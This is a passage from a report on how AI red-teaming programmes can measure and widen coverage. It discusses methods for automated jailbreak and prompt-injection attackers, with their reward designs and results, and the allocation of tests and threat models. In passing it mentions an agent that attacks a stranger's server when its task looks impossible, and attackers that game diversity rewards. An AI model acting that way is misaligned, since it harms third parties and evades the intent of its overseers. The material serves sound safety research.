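The estimate fell in round 2 because the team stopped looking elsewhere, so round 2 alone makes it look as if the team has found everything. The next attack of this kind may well reveal nothing new, but at least 37 types from round 1 are missing from round 2. The model hasn't changed, so those weaknesses are presumably still there. In a real programme, the developer might have fixed them between rounds, which the team could check by rerunning the old attacks on the current model.

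Repetition lowers the estimate even if the team's strategy hasn't changed. If the team added 100 copies of a familiar attack to its round 1 results, the estimate would drop from 25% to 12.5%. Contest participants who submit dozens of near-copies would have the same effect, so near-copies should count as one finding. The estimate also depends on how the team defines a type. It stays close to 100% if every new wording is a type, because almost every attack is then new, but it soon reaches zero if the only types are a few broad families.

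Software testers have a related problem, because many fuzzers use earlier results to choose their next inputs. In the *STADS* example, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the library's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The paper attributes this jump to the fuzzer's adaptation. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs when fuzzers adapt.

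A trained red-team attacker may be a worse case than the fuzzers that *STADS* describes. Those fuzzers keep an input when it reaches something new, so adaptation leads them towards unexplored code, and the effect of adaptation fades as discoveries become rare. An attacker rewarded only for success adapts towards what has already worked, so its Good-Turing estimate could keep improving as its search narrows.

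Feffer and colleagues write that instructions "implicitly bound the harms an exercise can surface". *STADS* compares this problem to surveying the world's rain forests without Madagascar. The survey would miss many species that live only there, however thoroughly it covered the rest. Similarly, if a programme's scenarios involve only lone attackers and no states or groups, running more of them will not produce the data needed to estimate what is missing.

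The most direct check is to search again with a different method. *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015), a mathematical study that uses Good-Turing estimation, states that it assumes another search technique wouldn't change the results dramatically. Red teams can seldom assume this. For instance, Anthropic's staff found a type of role-play attack that its crowd workers had missed.

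Suppose two teams work separately on one scenario and each finds 40 types of attack. If 38 are the same, the teams have probably found most of what people like them can find. If only five are the same, a standard calculation from wildlife surveys (40 × 40 / 5) gives an estimated total of about 320 types, of which the teams together have found 75. The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, but teams with the same training, instructions or supplier tend to overlap more, which makes the estimate too low.

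Another way to check an estimation method is to try it where the answer is known. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes this for software, using artificial programs in which researchers know how much code a fuzzer could reach. A developer could similarly train a set of known weaknesses into a test model and see how many its red team finds. If the team reports an estimate near zero when it has missed half of the planted weaknesses, the developer has good reason to doubt the team's estimate for a real model.

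## How to widen testing, and what the remedies achieve

A team whose tests are concentrated in a few cells can change how its automated attackers search, which mostly widens the range of attacks within a scenario. It can also change who chooses the scenarios, what they must write down and how they divide the tests, which can widen the list of scenarios. Changes to the automated search are easier to evaluate, because researchers can run the same attacker twice with one rule changed.

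### A grid with one attack in each cell

In 2024 several groups tried to stop automated attackers from repeating themselves. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, gave the attacker a grid to fill. One side lists ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and the other lists ten attack styles, such as role-play and deliberate misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for its combination. The grid, which they call an archive, fills up through a repeated cycle:

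1. Pick an existing attack at random, then pick a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the attack for the new cell's risk category, and then for its style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target model, and have a judge model compare the response with the one that the cell's current attack produced.
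5. Keep whichever attack drew the more harmful response.

The first step directs more attempts to areas where the target still resists. This counters the drift towards easy harms expected of an attacker rewarded only for success. Samvelyan and colleagues add that choosing the cell beforehand offsets the biases of the rewriting model, which might otherwise leave out whole categories.

After 2,000 cycles, about 92% of the attacks in the archive worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked against two other small models. These figures are the share of cells that hold a working attack after an average of 20 cycles per cell, so they are closer to a measure of coverage than to an ordinary attack success rate. The main judge, GPT-4, accepted any unsafe response, even one that didn't match the cell's risk category. A second judge required a match and gave broadly similar results.

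The experiments also suggest that searching many cells together helps because an attack that works for one harm is a useful starting point for another. One comparison version wrote its attacks from scratch, and another rewrote attacks only within their own cell. Both did worse than the full method. Samvelyan and colleagues also report that models trained on the archive's attacks became more resistant to attacks that weren't in it.

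Each cycle needs two rewrites, a response from the target and several judgements, so the amount of work grows quickly as the grid gets larger. The published grid has no dimension for the actor. Adding five types of actor would create 500 cells, which would take 10,000 cycles at the same effort per cell. The method also can't add a harm that its designers left out. If the grid has no row for attacks on power networks, the archive can fill every cell and look complete without containing any such attack.

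A later version, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps every attack that passes a quality threshold instead of one per cell. This shows more clearly how many weaknesses a cell contains, but it doesn't add any cells. Both methods use risk categories adapted from the taxonomy behind the safety classifier Llama Guard, so running one as a check on the other would reveal little about harms missing from that taxonomy.

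### Paying for novelty

Other researchers changed the attacker's reward. *DiveR-CT* (2024) describes earlier work by Hong and colleagues, who compared each new attack with the attacker's previous ones and gave extra reward for novelty.

The arithmetic of GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, shows how such a bonus can work. In the earlier example, 12 of 16 attempts followed a favoured pattern, and eight of them succeeded. Two of the other four also succeeded, but the scores of those four summed to −1.03, so training made them less common. If a success with an unusual pattern earns 1.5 instead of 1, the mean reward rises to about 0.69 and the scores of the four unusual attempts sum to +0.45, so training makes them more common. The bonus must be more than a third of a point to have this effect in this example. With a smaller bonus, the favoured pattern would still become more common,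 but more slowly.

Even a bonus of the right size can fail if the attacker earns it in an unintended way. RL-Hammer's attackers, for instance, collected their diversity reward by rewording the same strategy. *DiveR-CT* reports that rewarding attacks for differing in meaning from past ones can encourage variety at first, but that the effect weakens as training continues. A novelty reward therefore needs checking late in training as well as early. It also applies only to the attacks, so it can't by itself lead an attacker with a fixed list of harms to look beyond that list.

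### Choosing goals before attacks

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) divides red teaming into two stages. First, a language model produces a large and varied list of goals. Then the researchers train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives. The reward depends on the goal the attacker was given, so it can't earn that reward by pursuing an easier one.

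To generate goals for attacks hidden in material that a model reads, the researchers showed a language model a few examples and asked for 200 more. For unsafe requests, they had a language model turn past human attacks into specific goals. Each goal comes with a criterion, such as "explains in detail how to embezzle money". A judge model estimates the probability that the response meets the criterion, and that probability becomes part of the reward. Specific criteria matter because a model that refuses to explain how to hijack a car may still explain how to launder money, and a general reward for "crime" wouldn't distinguish between the two.

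Beutel and colleagues found that even with varied goals, the attacker often relied on a fairly small set of tactics, although its attacks looked diverse by the usual measures. They therefore had it make several attempts in sequence, with the earlier ones in view, and rewarded each attempt for succeeding and for differing from those before it. They measured difference mainly by style and tactics, so that a change of topic would count for less. They report that the resulting attacks were highly effective and considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods.

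This method can widen both the harms and the attacks, and generating the goals takes little manual work. But the goals come from a language model's suggestions or from records of what earlier testers tried. A list built from Anthropic's 2022 crowd exercise, for example, would have contained no requests for harmful code. The goals in the published examples also describe what the response should contain, but not who is asking or what resources they have. A developer could add actors to the list, but the judge would then have to decide whether an answer would help that actor, which is much harder than checking whether the answer explains embezzlement.

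### Rewarding a new strategy

The difficulty of defining "different" led to a more elaborate reward in *PIPETTE*, for attackers that hide instructions in material an agent reads. It uses the paper's dictionary of attack strategies, the one that revealed how little variety two earlier attackers had. When an attack succeeds, a language model grades how completely the strategies in the dictionary explain it, and the program converts the grade to a scale from 0 to 1. The extra reward is

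coverage reward = success × (1 − explained)

where success is 1 or 0. A failed attack earns nothing, however unusual it is, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. A successful attack that uses a familiar trick earns almost nothing beyond the ordinary reward for success.

The researchers rebuild the dictionary at regular intervals to keep the attacker from finding one strategy that isn't in it and repeating that strategy for the rest of training. They keep the old strategies in the dictionary so that the attacker doesn't go back to them. The training also puts each type of reward on a common scale before adding them, because the all-or-nothing reward for success could otherwise outweigh the finer differences in coverage.

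The table compares the new attacker with RL-Hammer and PISmith. The first two rows give the share of 560 training tasks on which each attacker succeeded at least once. The other rows give the success rate of the most effective of three unfamiliar attacks against a target trained on each attacker's collection. "Reinforcement" means training the target by rewarding good outcomes, and "imitation" means training it to copy its own correct behaviour.

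| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | With coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks broken, Qwen3-4B | 33% | 69% | 71% |
| Training tasks broken, Llama-8B | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| Unfamiliar attacks, Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar attacks, Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Unfamiliar attacks, Llama-8B, reinforcement | 25% | 27.5% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar attacks, Llama-8B, imitation | 15% | 20% | 5% |

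The new attacker broke the most tasks, and its collection produced the most resistant target in all four comparisons. Its strategies also explained a separate set of attacks better than RL-Hammer's did, scoring about 0.60 and 0.77 on the two models, compared with 0.20 and 0.35. These scores are weaker evidence than the target's resistance, because the attacker earned its rewards from the same kind of grading and nobody has checked the grader against human judgement.

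The gains in resistance were measured on small tests. Each percentage in the last four rows is based on 40 tasks, so the advantage over the better of the two older attackers is three to six tasks. The new collections were also larger, and the researchers don't claim that variety explains the whole difference. Still, the results fit a finding from jailbreak research, which *PIPETTE* cites, that resistance to unfamiliar attacks depends on the variety of the training attacks as well as their number.

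Finding attacks this way takes extra language-model calls to describe and grade the strategies, and the dictionary has to be rebuilt. After imitation training on the new collection, the Llama model also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 30% instead of 40%. The researchers ran only one round, attacking the original model and then training it, so they couldn't have found weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. The attacker's tasks came from an existing benchmark, so the coverage reward widened the range of attack methods without changing the list of harms.

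### When a diversity reward breaks the attacker

Padmakumar and colleagues, whose attacker accepts any goal a user can describe, got mixed results with a simpler reward. Without a diversity reward, their best version succeeded on 85% of attempts at the kinds of goal it had trained on, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On unfamiliar kinds, it succeeded on 29% of attempts, compared with 21% for the untrained model.

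They then collected attacks from the untrained model and rewarded the attacker for producing attacks whose embeddings were far from theirs. In one configuration, attacks on unfamiliar goals succeeded more often, and the successful attacks on familiar goals were more varied than the untrained model's, though the success rate on familiar goals fell slightly. But when the team added the same reward to the configuration that had worked best without it, training collapsed, and the attacker became very poor even at familiar goals.

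The team couldn't explain the collapse. They had given the diversity reward the same weight as success, and a smaller weight might have prevented it, but they lacked the computing power to try others. The fixed comparison set may be another weakness, although nobody has shown that it caused the collapse. An attacker can move far from a set that never changes and then stay in one place, so *PIPETTE* keeps updating its dictionary.

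Padmakumar and colleagues had expected the reward to make the attacks more creative, but they found no new features in the ones they read. The measured distance between attacks may therefore have increased without the attacks using more strategies.

The same experiments suggest that varying the attacker's instructions is a gentler remedy. For each goal, a language model proposed 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise the request, and the attacker was given different combinations. The attacks tended to use these suggestions, so they varied even without a diversity reward. An earlier version trained on only one goal was more prone to shortcuts. When that goal was malware, it learned to ask vaguely for a "script for security purposes", because the detector checked only whether the answer contained code. Supplying many goals and disguises takes little effort, but the attacker then depends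 on the person or model that wrote the suggestions.

### How evenly to spread the tests

In all these methods, someone must supply goals or categories and a way to recognise success. People therefore still choose the actors and harms, even when models write every attack.

A programme that already has a list of scenarios can assign testers to particular combinations instead of letting them choose. The uneven effort in the 2026 Gray Swan contest showed that publishing the list isn't enough. Assignment would correct the imbalance, but organisers must find testers who know enough to play each part, and some testers may be weaker outside their usual subject. Some combinations may also still get little testing because people decline distressing topics.

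Assigning tests to cells also means deciding how many each cell should get. An even division can leave the gravest threat with too few tests, especially if the failure there is rare. Suppose a programme has 10,000 attempts to divide among twelve cells. The model fails once in 3,000 attempts in the gravest cell and once in 100 in each of the others. The table gives the probability of finding at least one failure in a cell if the attempts are independent.

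| How the programme divides its attempts | Gravest cell | Each other cell |
|---|---|---|
| All in the gravest cell | 10,000 attempts, 96% | No attempts, 0% |
| Evenly | 833 attempts, 24% | 833 attempts, over 99% |
| Half in the gravest cell, the rest evenly | 5,000 attempts, 81% | About 455 attempts, 99% |

Moving from the first division to the second gains eleven cells but makes it likely that the programme will miss the gravest failure. The third gives up much less and still covers the common failures almost perfectly, because a few hundred attempts are enough to find them. Real programmes don't know the failure rates in advance, so they can't calculate the best division this way. But the example supports reserving a share of the tests for neglected cells and allocating the rest by risk. The first few hundred tests in an untested cell can be worth far more than the same number added to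 a heavily tested one, and the programme can move its effort once it learns from them where failures are common.

Some neglected scenarios are too far-fetched to be worth testing, so any rule for dividing tests among scenarios still depends on risk estimates, which most published frameworks lack.

### Exercises that don't name a harm

Some testers have to work without the list to find harms that are missing from it. Anthropic's loosely instructed crowd workers surprised the researchers, although their coverage also had gaps. The results depend heavily on who the testers are, so an open-ended exercise works best with people whose backgrounds differ from the designers' and from each other's.

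Automated attackers are poorly suited to finding harms that nobody has described in advance. Beutel and colleagues have to state what would count as success for each goal before training begins. Padmakumar and colleagues can generate the scoring questions automatically, but still need a description of the goal. People in an open-ended exercise can recognise such a harm after seeing it.

That flexibility makes the results a lot of work to process. Reviewers must read findings that don't fit any category, and specialists may have to judge whether an unfamiliar answer is dangerous. Success rates are also hard to compare between rounds, because the testers may have tried different things. An exercise spread over everything the testers can think of will rarely include enough attempts to find a very rare failure. So open-ended testing is better for finding new scenarios than for measuring known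 ones.

Findings that reviewers couldn't classify, such as the attacks tagged "Other" in Anthropic's exercise, are the most likely to change the list of scenarios. A programme could review these findings after each round, write new scenarios for any serious ones, and assign testers to those scenarios in the next round. This requires a clear commitment to update the list, and SaferAI found no such commitment in any of the twelve frameworks.

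### Writing down the actor in advance

Evaluators may test for many harms while imagining only one kind of attacker. Zhang proposes that they fix a profile of the attacker before testing, using the six attributes of knowledge, organisation and resources described earlier. He compares this to a pre-analysis plan, in which medical researchers or economists commit to a method before seeing the data.

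Whether a team chooses its threat actor before or after testing can change what it reports. Suppose a model gives little help to a complete beginner but a lot to a small group of trained chemists. A team that chooses the actor after seeing the results can say it was testing the risk from beginners and report that the model passed. If it had named the chemists beforehand, it would have to report the problem. Even a team with no wish to mislead could make the favourable choice, because either description of the test will seem reasonable in hindsight.

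A profile built from attributes can also describe a plausible group that nobody has caught using AI. Zhang points out that established security frameworks, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, are by contrast organised around behaviour that people have already observed.

A profile is quick to write but takes more work to use, since the testers, tools and time limit should match it. It also doesn't ensure that the team chooses well. Amazon's detailed profiles still repeated one lone attacker across three weapons, though outsiders could see the repetition because of the detail. Zhang's taxonomy is a proposal built from earlier research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and it doesn't show whether teams that use it choose a wider range of actors. It covers people who misuse models, so it leaves out scenarios in which the model itself is the actor.

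Outsiders can check a team's assumptions only if the developer publishes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Under its checklist, a report should explain the threat model behind each test and which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability. It should also state what evidence would overturn its conclusions, whether the developer registered those conditions in advance, and whether anyone disagreed about how to interpret the results.

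The standard comes with a three-page template, so it should add little paperwork. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report. They note that developers often write these reports under commercial time pressure, when a clear list of what to include would be most useful.

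But STREAM covers how tests are reported, not their quality. Nothing on its checklist requires a developer to say which threats it decided not to test. A developer could satisfy it with ten carefully documented tests that all involve a lone novice and the same virus. Adding one item to the checklist, a list of the scenarios the team considered and rejected, with reasons, would address this. The standard also applies only to benchmarks for now, although McCaslin and colleagues think many of its criteria apply to other methods and risks.

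### Listing threats first or ranking them first

Computer security has structured methods for finding threats, and one small trial is directly relevant to the trade-off between breadth and concentration. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two methods by having seven specialists from the car industry analyse a system that lets a driver or mechanic update a vehicle's software through a phone.

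A team of three used STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat, such as impersonating a user or tampering with data. They drew a diagram of the system, listed the threats to each part, and ranked them at the end. A team of four used an extended version that begins by ranking what needs protection and then considers only the threats to the highest-ranked items. After a training session, both teams had six hours for the analysis.

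The team that ranked first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail how an attack would work and whether it was feasible. The team that listed first found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Tuma and colleagues found no difference between the methods in productivity or in how soon the important threats appeared.

Only one team used each method, so the differences could be due to the people as easily as to the methods. The team that ranked first also had an extra member, a trainee, and someone on the other team arrived half an hour late on the last day. Tuma and colleagues chose a small study to watch experienced people closely under realistic conditions. The study is better evidence of how the two methods direct a discussion than of how many threats teams would find with each one elsewhere.

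Ranking first seems an efficient way for a red-team programme to examine threats it already understands, but a mistake in the initial ranking can remove a threat before anyone has described it. For example, a method that followed only the top-ranked risks would have left AISI's outdated judgement about internet access unexamined. One compromise is to list threats systematically whenever a new generation of models gains new abilities, and to rank first between those reviews. The full listing takes more of the specialists' time and produces many threats that the team will later discard, so repeating it for every minor release would be wasteful.

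Neither method gives a team a way to deal with a threat that none of its members can imagine. STRIDE at least makes the team consider each part of the system, but its six threat types come from software security. An agent that attacks a stranger's server because its task looks impossible doesn't clearly fit any of them.

### Independent scenario-setters and new teams

The remaining option is to change who sets the scenarios. Majumdar and colleagues argue that a red team should combine technical staff with policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the system will be used. They want the team to start before anyone builds the system, when it can ask whether AI is needed for the purpose at all, how an adversary might exploit the system, and what the system must never be allowed to do. The project's managers have usually settled or overlooked these questions by the time testers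 receive a finished model.

This could widen testing more than any change to an attacker's reward, because it opens the list of harms and the assumptions behind it to challenge. It also takes more effort, because senior people have to give it time throughout a project. Majumdar and colleagues support their proposal with the history of military and security red teams, but that history is only partly encouraging, since Israel's official devil's advocate helped little in 2023.

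Testers' independence has to extend to how they think. If each team has a 30% chance of thinking of a particular scenario, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three teams thinking independently will propose it (1 − 0.7³). Three teams that share the same training, list of past incidents and supplier (OpenAI and Anthropic both used Irregular) may do hardly better than one.

Rotating testers is another way to bring in different habits. A person who has spent two years attacking one model will know which tricks work and may stop trying others. But replacing everyone at once would lose specialist skills and comparable results, and new testers would spend time rediscovering known weaknesses. A programme could avoid much of this by keeping its repeat tests and specialists and rotating only the people who propose new scenarios.

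A programme can check with little effort whether rotation helps. Each new group writes its own list of scenarios before it sees the existing one. Reviewers who don't know where each scenario came from then judge which ones deserve testing, and the programme counts how many of those were missing from the existing list. If several groups in a row add nothing, the list may be nearly complete, or the programme may be recruiting the same kind of people each time. Recruiting the next group from a different profession or country would help show which explanation is right.
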